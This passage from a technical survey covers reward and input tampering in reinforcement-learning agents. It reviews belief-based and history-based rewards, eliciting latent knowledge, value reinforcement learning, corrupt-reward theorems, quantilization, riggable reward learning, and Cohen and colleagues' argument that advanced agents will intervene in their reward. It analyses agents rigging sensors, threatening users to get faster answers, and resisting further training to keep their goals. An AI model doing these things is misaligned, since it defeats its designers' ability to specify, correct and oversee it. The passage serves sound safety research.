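Hibbard gives a general reason to expect the same result elsewhere. An agent of this kind scores higher when it estimates the hidden variables more accurately, which requires it to keep observing the world. But he offers only the two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents, a limitation he acknowledges. The description may also match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once, and the agent then fails or keeps searching.

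The argument also depends on the world being partly random. An agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world can predict everything without looking, so it has no reason to keep observing. It would then neither lose nor gain anything by opening the box. But if the model contained a small error, an agent that had stopped looking would never find out.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

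A simpler remedy in the causal-diagram analysis is a history-based reward function, which takes the complete record of actions and observations as input. It can therefore distinguish an agent that pushed a diamond into the goal area from one that taped a picture of a diamond to its lens. In the grid, such a function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step to the right and then stops, which puts the real diamond in the goal area.

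Claim 7 generalizes this example. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering. The proof constructs a function that rewards the agent only as long as its actions match that policy. The condition that such a policy exists is weak, but it can fail. If a robot had to find diamonds scattered at random in a dark warehouse, its observations might contain too little information for any policy to succeed reliably.

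The result is sound but of little practical use. Designers who could write this reward function would already have the policy and could install it directly. They normally use rewards because recognizing a finished task is easier than specifying how to do it. A useful history-based reward function would recognize success however the agent achieved it, and Claim 7 does not show how to write one.

Like any other reward function, a history-based one cannot penalize an agent that has replaced it, so Everitt and colleagues suggest combining history-based rewards with the remedies for reward-function tampering.

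### Rewards computed from beliefs

An agent that plans with a predictive model usually keeps a summary of its history, called a belief state. This might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues interpret Hibbard's proposal as using the belief state $B_t$ as the input to the reward function, so that the reward at step $t$ is $R(B_t; \Theta)$. Observations then affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs.

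The diagram still contains a path from the agent's action to the camera and on to the reward, but it now runs through those beliefs:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to B_2 \to R_2.$$

Since this path remains, the diagram alone cannot prove that the agent has no motive to tamper with the camera. The protection comes from the agent using a good model to interpret evidence. If it knows it has taped a fake diamond to its lens, seeing a diamond there does not make it more confident that the goal area contains one.

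How the reward depends on the agent's confidence also matters. Suppose the agent is 97 percent sure that the diamond is in the goal area and could do nothing about it if it were gone. Under Hibbard's averaging formula, it expects a score of 0.97 whether or not it looks. Now suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent is at least 95 percent sure and 0 otherwise. Without looking, the agent gets 1. If it looks, it has a 3 percent chance of finding the diamond missing, so it expects only 0.97 and would do better to cover its camera.

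Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that it has completed the task, which would encourage it to produce evidence of completion. This works until the evidence is clear enough to earn the reward. After that, the same rule can reward the agent for avoiding evidence that the task is incomplete, whereas Hibbard's average never gives it a reason to avoid information.

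Belief states also have no standard format. Suppose the world is in either state 1 or state 2. One predictive model might represent 90 percent confidence in state 1 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while another represents the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function that returns the first number encourages an agent with the first model to bring about state 1, but encourages an agent with the second model to bring about state 2. Switching from one format to the other therefore reverses the agent's goal, even though the reward function and the world stay the same. Tampering could cause such a switch, but so could further training.

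An agent whose predictive model may change thus faces the same kind of time inconsistency as one whose reward function may change, and the same two designs are available. The TI-considering agent (Claim 8) takes into account how a new model would alter its later actions, so it may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model. It might resist further training, even if this would improve its predictions. It could also protect its goal by making sure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function.

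The TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would govern all its later actions. According to Claim 9, it has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent must also plan as if it would never use its later models for information about the world. Such an agent would not resist further training, even training that reversed its goal. Its designers would have to check after every update that the reward function still interpreted the beliefs correctly.

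Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve the input-tampering problem, but only if the reward function correctly determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. If it misclassifies some beliefs, the agent can get reward by bringing about situations that lead to those beliefs. An agent covered by Claim 9 has no incentive to disturb the relationship between its beliefs and the world, which should make its beliefs interpretable, at least in principle.

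The beliefs also have to contain the relevant information. A model that learns only to predict observations needs to track the diamonds only if they might affect some future observation. In the grid they can, because the agent's view starts out clear and trying to add a fifth fake removes all the others. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the real diamonds would never affect another observation, and the model could stop representing them without predicting less accurately.

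A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarizes, so designers can use a history-based reward to express any task they could express with a belief-based one. Beliefs are more convenient because the agent has already condensed a long history into what it needs for planning. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine which kind of reward function is easier to design.

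They also combine the remedies for both kinds of tampering in a single agent. At step $k$, this agent scores future beliefs with its current reward function, $R(B_t; \Theta_k)$, and ignores how later changes to the function or the model would affect its actions. They argue that under reasonable assumptions the agent has no instrumental goal of tampering with either the reward function or its inputs.

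### Finding the diamond in a learned model

To write a belief-based reward function for collecting diamonds, designers have to find the part of the agent's model that represents diamonds. In Hibbard's first example, this was easy because the model had only one variable that the agent could not see. A large neural network has no variable that obviously represents diamonds, and its designers did not choose what its internal numbers represent.

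In his 2013 note, Hibbard acknowledged that his approach needs an accurate model of the world, but argued that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer to worries about inaccurate models, but even when the model is perfectly accurate, the designers still have to identify which part of it represents diamonds. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer makes wrong predictions, which it can learn from. If the designers attach the reward to the wrong variable, the agent's predictions are as good as before, so nothing in its experience of the world reveals the mistake.

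Designers could try to teach the concept by example. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, examined this approach in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), using the case of an agent that learns to build bridges. People show the agent many scenes, each labeled as successful bridge-building or not, and the agent learns a classifier over its observations. It can then get a positive classification by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Demski notes that current-reward evaluation does not prevent this. The designers can add videos to the negative examples, but they cannot anticipate every trick, especially if the agent keeps learning after the classifier has stopped learning.

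In what Demski calls model-utility learning, the classifier instead works on the state of the agent's world model. The agent would then reject a new kind of fake for the right reason, because its model would contain no bridge. To deal with changes of format like the one from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes.

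However, the labels fit another concept at least as well as the intended one. The agent's model includes the people who labeled the examples, so the classifier could learn to pick out "scenes that people labeled as bridges for this system" instead of bridges. If people labeled 1,000 scenes and made three mistakes, the concept of a bridge would match 997 labels, while the concept of being labeled a bridge would match all 1,000. Adding negative examples does not help, because people label those too. A preference for simple concepts might still favor real bridges, but Demski considers the unintended concept simple too.

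Demski suggests asking people to classify imaginary examples, including worlds where bridges exist but nobody is labeling anything. The two concepts give different answers in those worlds. For this to work, the agent would have to describe possible states of its model in terms people can understand, which he regards as a difficult problem in itself.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of a camera. The AI's predictive model might represent the theft even though people watching the screen would see nothing wrong. The designers therefore train a second program, called a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as whether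 the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that gives the true answer does as well as one that works out what a person would conclude from the cameras. The two give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, and then nobody can supply the correct label. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training strategies and described how each might still produce the wrong reporter, but they left the problem open.

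These examples assume that the agent's model contains the right concept. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) questions this assumption. He argues that what people value depends mostly on variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They want strangers to be happy, including strangers they will never meet, and merely believing it would not satisfy them. But someone might also want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to that wish. An AI that used the person's model would make bad predictions, while one that used a better model might have no variable for what the person cares about.

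Asking people to rate possible futures has the same difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from different worlds and asks which they prefer. People give low ratings to pictures of mass graves, which mostly appear in news reports, but don't notice killings the pictures leave out. The AI may then conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking them to rate its actions instead would require them to foresee the consequences, and some actions might not fit their model of the world at all. Premodern people, for example, could not have evaluated genetic engineering.

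The seriousness of this objection depends on the task. Wentworth points out that trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and that examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to recognize the pattern. The same should be true of diamonds, so a diamond collector is probably among the easier cases. This partly supports Hibbard's expectation that designers of agents for the physical world can write descriptions that match something in the learned model. The support is weaker for his example of John Smith's health, because people can disagree about borderline cases of health even when they know all the physical facts.

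Designers might instead try to specify people and let them determine the rest. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), calls this a compressed pointer. The agent's goal is to cooperate with people in achieving their goals, and it can have that goal before it knows much about theirs.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, formally defined one such approach. His agent uses its learned model to simulate people, who picture a possible future and assign it a value. The designers then have to identify people in the model, but not everything people care about. However, like the AI he had once proposed to maximize life satisfaction, this agent could raise its score by making people easier to please. Hibbard proposed assigning a value of 0 to past actions that had raised people's valuations in this way, so that the agent would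 learn to avoid similar actions. He found it hard to imagine a proof that this would work, and thought designers might have to settle for an estimate of its chance of success.

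## Learning the reward from feedback the agent could corrupt

Hibbard's proposal requires designers to describe the goal in terms that match something in the agent's model. Designers who cannot do this could instead give feedback and let the agent infer the goal from it. Several designs follow Dewey and have the agent treat reward, or other feedback, as evidence about the goal. But the agent's actions can also change that evidence.

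### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state $s$. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state and issues an inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent knows neither $u^*$ nor the inner reward. It receives $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where the delusion $d_s$ represents the condition of its sensors in that state. Working sensors leave the inner reward unchanged, while sensors the agent has rigged might turn every inner reward into 1.

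The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts events: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of then observing reward $r$. The second, $C$, concerns the goal: $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the combined probability of all the functions that assign $r$ to state $s$. After observing a reward, the agent rules out every function that assigns the state a different number. The value of an action is

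$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} u(s) \Big[ \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) \Big].$$

Without further restrictions, this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner, even though it treats reward as evidence. Once it has observed $r$ in state $s$, every utility function it still considers possible assigns that state a utility of $r$, so its expected utility always equals its observed reward.

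In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent considers two utility functions. Both give 0 to a neutral position. The true one gives $-1$ to a loss and the other gives it 1, and the agent assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensors to report 1, only the function that rewards losing fits this evidence, so the agent values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

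To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to choose only consistency-preserving actions, for which $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ the action might lead to. Losing with rigged sensors violates this constraint because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 but gives only 1/3 probability to the function that assigns 1 to that state.

For a permitted action, the constraint and Bayes' rule together give

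$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, \frac{C(u)\, C(r \mid s, u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u).$$

A particular reward can still change the agent's beliefs about its goal, but the agent cannot expect them to move in any particular direction. Similarly, deciding to look in the fridge should not make someone more confident that there is milk in it, though seeing milk should. The value of a permitted action then simplifies to

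$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

which no longer contains the observed reward. Losing is now worth $2/3 \times (-1) + 1/3 \times 1 = -1/3$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Designers do not have to list the actions that count as wireheading, or find where the agent's model represents the condition of the sensors, because the agent only compares two probabilities that it can already compute. Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with rigged sensors and got the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with working sensors.

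### What the constraint costs

The proof requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensors work. Designers could arrange this by picking a few states where they are sure the sensors work, perhaps in a laboratory, and choosing the probabilities $C(u)$ to reproduce the agent's reward predictions there. Two well-chosen states were enough for the 10 candidate functions in the simulation. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well this would work for infinitely many candidates and how much error the result can tolerate.

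The constraint is also very strict. If every action has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the sensors so that they always report 0, then in general no action satisfies the constraint. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists, and suggest studying a version of the constraint that has to hold only on average over states.

The constraint still permits some delusions. If the two chess functions were equally likely, the agent could rewire its sensors to swap $-1$ and 1, since each reward would remain as likely as before. It would then draw the wrong conclusion from the judge's verdict on a loss. The agent gains nothing from this, and Everitt and Hutter assume that it will not tamper with its sensors without a motive.

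Another problem arises if one of the candidate functions assigns each state whatever number the sensors report there. This function fits every possible reward, just as the concept of "being labeled a bridge" fits every label in Demski's example. An agent that gave it enough weight would have a direct motive to rig its sensors. Everitt and Hutter prove that the motive disappears if every candidate ignores the condition of the sensors. But to exclude candidates that don't, designers would have to separate the sensors from the rest of the world in the agent's model. Everitt and Hutter also suggest that such candidates might start with too little weight to matter.

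The largest gap is that the theorem covers a single action, whereas learning a goal is useful only for later actions. An agent could instead score each future with its present beliefs about the goal, as in current-reward evaluation, but Everitt and Hutter point out that it would then have a motive to stop learning. They left the extension to many steps for future work.

### Corrupt rewards and the no-free-lunch theorem

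Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examined agents that act over many steps without knowing where their rewards are wrong. Their corrupt-reward process is a Markov decision process with an added corruption function, which maps the intended reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The model is broader than reward tampering because it also covers badly written reward functions and misread human behavior.

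"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures performance by regret, which is how much less intended reward the agent gets than an agent that knows the true process. Its no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any intended reward function and any corruption function might be the real one, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with another that produces the same observations but has the opposite intended rewards. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one world both observed rewards are correct, and in the other they are swapped. If the robot spends $x$ out of 100 steps in the shower, it earns an intended reward of $x$ in the first world and $100 - x$ in the second. Its regret is therefore $100 - x$ in the first and $x$ in the second, so in at least one world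 it is 50 or more, at least half the worst policy's regret of 100. A more intelligent robot could not avoid this, because its observations would still be the same in both worlds.

Designers therefore have to assume something about the corruption. Suppose they can guarantee that at most two of 100 states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence of intended reward still loses 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the worst case.

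After visiting every state, such an agent settles on the one it judges best from the evidence. But the same evidence could come from a world with two corrupt states, where the one the agent chose is nearly worthless and the one that looks worst of all is really the best. The result holds for almost all prior beliefs, but it concerns the worst case. An agent whose prior describes the likely corruption well could still do well on average.

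### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. If the reward observed in a state is too high, the agent never receives evidence of the error. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good thing to do. It could also learn from stories about how people behave, or from careful evaluations it receives in the laboratory. The idea later became the basis of a training algorithm called decoupled approval.

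The advantage comes from assuming that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and in both the agent receives reports that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. At least one state gives correct reports, and the reports from both states agree, so the agent knows both rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner would observe 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and could conclude only that at least one observation was correct.

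More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's intended reward from a report received in a state the designers know to be safe, or from a majority vote among reports received in more than $2q$ different states. With three corrupt rooms, reports from seven rooms are enough, because at least four must be correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent can learn every state's reward in one of these ways and maximizes expected intended reward, its average regret per step falls to zero over time.

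The majority vote fails if the same error occurs everywhere, for example because the person answering has a mistaken view of showers. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions cannot change the corruption function. One case that Everitt and colleagues list as unsolved is an agent that builds a delusion box around itself. If a robot wore such a box from room to room, all seven reports it received would come from the same source, so a majority vote could not correct them.

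Some agents learn from what people do instead of what they say. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the agent infers a person's goal from that person's actions. Everitt and colleagues report that safety researchers informally debated whether this protects the agent. Some thought it did, because the agent uses its sensory data only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt it.

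Their counterexample has two states. In the second, the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay. Either the person prefers that state and manages to remain there half the time, or the person is trying to leave and succeeds half the time, while the agent's sensors misread every attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations in both states. An agent that considers corruption less likely stays in the second state forever, and its regret is the maximum possible if the person wanted to leave. Everitt and colleagues add that this counterexample had to be more contrived than one for an ordinary reinforcement learner, so agents like this one may be less vulnerable.

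### Choosing at random among high rewards

When no second source of feedback is available, designers can make the agent optimize less hard. A quantilizing agent, an idea from Jessica Taylor, explores every state and then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. The shower may have the highest observed reward, but if many other states also pass the threshold, the robot probably ends up in one of them.

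Everitt and colleagues derive a guarantee for environments where the agent can stay in any state and high rewards are common, in the sense that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the $N$ states pass any threshold $\delta$. At most $q$ of those states are corrupt, and the others give an intended reward of at least $\delta$. The agent's expected intended reward per step is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

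The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/N}$, which limits the regret to $1 - (1 - \sqrt{q/N})^2$ per step. If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. At 1 percent the limit is 0.19, and at 4 percent it is 0.36.

They tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each giving 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average intended reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience.

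| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.2$ | Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.5$ | Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did much better with two or four goal tiles, though its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit the same tiles, since no tile gives an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. An even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would earn 0.45, so the figures of 0.13 and 0.05 are puzzling and suggest the agent did not choose evenly.

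Quantilization might help against deliberate tampering because taking control of the reward signal may require a rare and precise sequence of actions, while there are usually many ways to do a task. But this advantage shrinks as the agent finds more ways to tamper. When the agent cannot stay in one high-reward state, it has to choose between whole policies, and the guarantee can become very weak. Everitt and colleagues call their general version of quantilization impractical because it has to estimate the value of every policy that bases its actions only on the current state.

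### Choosing whom to ask

Feedback can also mislead an agent when every signal arrives intact. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and maximize it at the same time. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the complete history $h$. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from what the history reveals about the environment $\mu$:

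$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

One requirement for the learning process is that the right reward function be a fact about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. A weaker requirement is that the process be unriggable, meaning that the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever that parent answers as the goal. Banking is easier, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor function pays 1. The same rule can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

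| Child's belief about the answers | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, equally likely | even chance of either | even chance of either | uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | even chance of either | even chance of either | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

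In the third case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. Now suppose that asking her lowers the score by 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. The child accepts a certain loss under both functions in order to choose which one applies.

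This can happen even when the parents' answers are uncertain. If a parent says "banker" with probability $p$, asking that parent is worth $10p + (1-p) = 1 + 9p$. If the probability is 0.7 for the mother and 0.5 for the father, the child would give up as many as 1.8 points to ask the mother rather than the father, even if the father knows more about careers.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, the agent will accept such a loss under some relabeling of the reward functions.

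The experiment trained agents on a small grid containing the parents, a pile of money worth 10 under the banker reward function, and a stethoscope worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Each step reduced the score by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her before fetching the money, although it could already predict her answer. It scored 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither and went for the money. Its reward function therefore stayed an even mixture of the banker and doctor functions, under which it scored 4.9. Under the doctor function alone, it scored $-0.1$.

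An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards it when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance of getting a reward function that favors white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

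The second row of the table has the same weakness. If the right career were a fact about the world that either parent's answer could settle, then in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", both would have to be the right career. The child's choice of whom to ask therefore partly creates the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behavior. In the career example, the counterpart uses odd mixtures, such as 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function when both parents favor banking. The theorem applies to the chess agent too, so some uninfluenceable process would also make it reverse the rule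 and lose, which shows that a goal the agent can't influence may still not be sensible.

### Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions

In their 2021 causal-diagram analysis, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build uninfluenceable learning. A direct learning agent tries to maximize the intended reward itself. The intended reward function $\Theta_*$ is hidden, and the agent learns about it from data $D_t$ that the user provides, such as corrections or demonstrations. The agent's action can affect the data, but the data affect reward only through what the agent does next:

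$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

According to Claim 4, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim depends on the same three assumptions as Claim 2, with the user's data in place of the reward function.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent might think the user equally likely to want only rocks or only diamonds. If it doesn't ask, it can expect a reward of at most 0 per step, because anything it collects is as likely to lower its reward as to raise it. If it asks first, it can expect $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$ per step, because it is equally likely to end up collecting two rocks or one diamond. It therefore seeks out the user, even in a far corner where a TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go.

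The same calculation shows how a motive to gain information can lead to the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues warn about. The agent loses 1.5 points for every step it waits for an answer. If the user would take 20 steps to reply but only 2 under threat, the agent gains 27 points by threatening the user. It holds back only if it expects the intended reward function to subtract more than 27 points for the threat.

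The second design uses a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have been in force if the agent had followed some fixed safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write one itself and put that in the envelope. If the agent is instead told to maximize the function that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by forging one, because the forgery contains no information about what the envelope would otherwise have held.

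Designers can convert any learning process in this way. They choose a safe policy, and for each possible environment the agent works out which reward function the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. By Claim 5, and under the assumptions that apply to TI-considering agents, the agent's only instrumental goal concerning the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. If the safe policy in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict the correction it would receive there and start collecting diamonds without going to the user.

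The choice of safe policy can determine the goal. In the career grid, Armstrong and colleagues chose the policy of walking to the mother, so the correct career was whatever she would say. If they had chosen walking to the father, his answer would have been correct instead. When each parent's answer was an independent coin toss, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but earned an average of only 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent earned 5.0.

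A counterfactual agent can also ignore a correction that its own behavior prompted. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a vase, and its owner changes the reward function to penalize breakages. If the robot had followed a safe policy of standing still, the vase would have survived and the owner would not have thought to change the reward function. The robot therefore has no reason to adopt the change.

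### An assumption that the agent's data cannot correct

A direct learning agent needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each piece of feedback for each possible intended reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn this rule from data within the model, because it never observes the intended reward function or the rewards that function would give. The designers have to supply the rule. When the feedback consists of a person's actions, they can assume that people usually choose the actions that best serve their goals, but this assumption poorly describes feedback that the agent has corrupted.

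An error in the likelihood can leave the agent with a false belief that is hard to correct. Suppose the user wants diamonds, but a faulty terminal near the agent always reports "rocks". The designers have told the agent that every report is independent and 90 percent likely to be right, whatever its source. Starting from even odds, one report makes the agent 90 percent confident that the user wants rocks. Ten reports raise the odds to $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The agent collects both rocks and scores $-2$ per step by the intended function, but it never observes that score. If the user then says "diamonds", the odds fall only by a factor of 9, so returning to even odds would take ten such corrections.

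The problem remains even if the agent estimates how reliable its sources are. If 90 percent of a user's reports are "diamonds", the user could want diamonds and report correctly 90 percent of the time, or want rocks and report correctly 10 percent of the time. These two possibilities are mirror images, like the worlds in the no-free-lunch proof, and the agent needs a prior assumption to favor one over the other. By comparing sources, the agent can detect that the terminal and the user disagree, but it needs a further assumption, such as a limit on the number of corrupt sources, to conclude which is right.

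Counterfactual reward functions avoid this difficulty. The agent can observe the functions its user actually installs, so it can learn how the user makes changes and predict which function the user would have installed under the safe policy. This works if the user makes changes in the same way under the safe policy as under the policy the agent follows. But the agent then maximizes the predicted function, including any mistakes in it.

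Designers would also have to define the learning process precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that an agent that learns by asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". They expect that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who doubt their likelihood therefore face a dilemma, because if they can change the process later, the agent has a way to influence it.

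Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent plans ahead for what it will learn about its goal but ignores the possibility that someone will change how it learns. If the agent trusted the faulty terminal, its user could replace the learning process with one that outputs the currently installed reward function, rather than having to outvote ten false reports. The agent would have no motive to prevent this. Like other TI-ignoring agents, it would also have no motive to stop anyone else from making such a change.

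## The argument that advanced agents will intervene in their reward anyway

Each of the designs above removes a particular motive to tamper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that any sufficiently advanced agent is likely to regain such a motive if it has to learn its goal from feedback while acting in a world it does not fully know. The feedback reaches the agent through a physical process, and the agent has to work out whether its goal is what the feedback measures or the feedback itself.

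### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. This sets aside the problem of writing a correct reward function. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and passes the number to the agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

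Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The box hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the box is farther from the agent's computer than the camera's image is. The two numbers have always matched as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. An agent that acts on the box hypothesis tries to improve the world, while one that acts on the camera hypothesis can hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

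The paper also lets the agent test the box hypothesis. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, which contradicts the hypothesis. No observation could contradict the camera hypothesis, because every reward the agent receives has come through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about feedback in general. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and nothing it observes can refute this.

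Their argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, comparing what it could learn from a test with what the test would cost.
3. It does not start with a large bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
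6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the test, and the last two concern what the agent does afterward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen supports the first with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To score well, it has to spend the early rounds guessing what each game rewards and checking its guesses. He expects much economically valuable work to require the same ability. He thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that satisfy the second assumption, though he does not consider this inevitable, since he has designed an agent that violates it.

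### When a test is worth its cost

A small calculation shows how little credence the camera hypothesis needs. Suppose the agent cares about its total reward over $m$ steps and earns $r$ per step by honest work. It gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$ and the box hypothesis the rest. The test takes one step. If the box hypothesis is true, that step pays nothing and the agent goes back to work, having lost $r$. If the camera hypothesis is true, the paper pays 1 at once and at every later step, so the agent gains $m(1-r)$. Testing therefore pays when

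$$p\,m(1-r) > (1-p)\,r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{r}{r + m(1-r)}.$$

With 100 steps and an honest reward of 0.6 per step, the agent risks losing 0.6 for a possible gain of 40, so it should test if $p$ exceeds about 1.5 percent.

Whether $p$ is that high depends on the agent's bias. If the agent weighs hypotheses as AIXI does, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior weight. The table shows how many bits longer the camera hypothesis can be than the box hypothesis before the test stops being worthwhile for an agent with an honest reward of 0.6.

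| Steps the agent cares about | Credence needed | Extra bits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.015% | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% | 19 |

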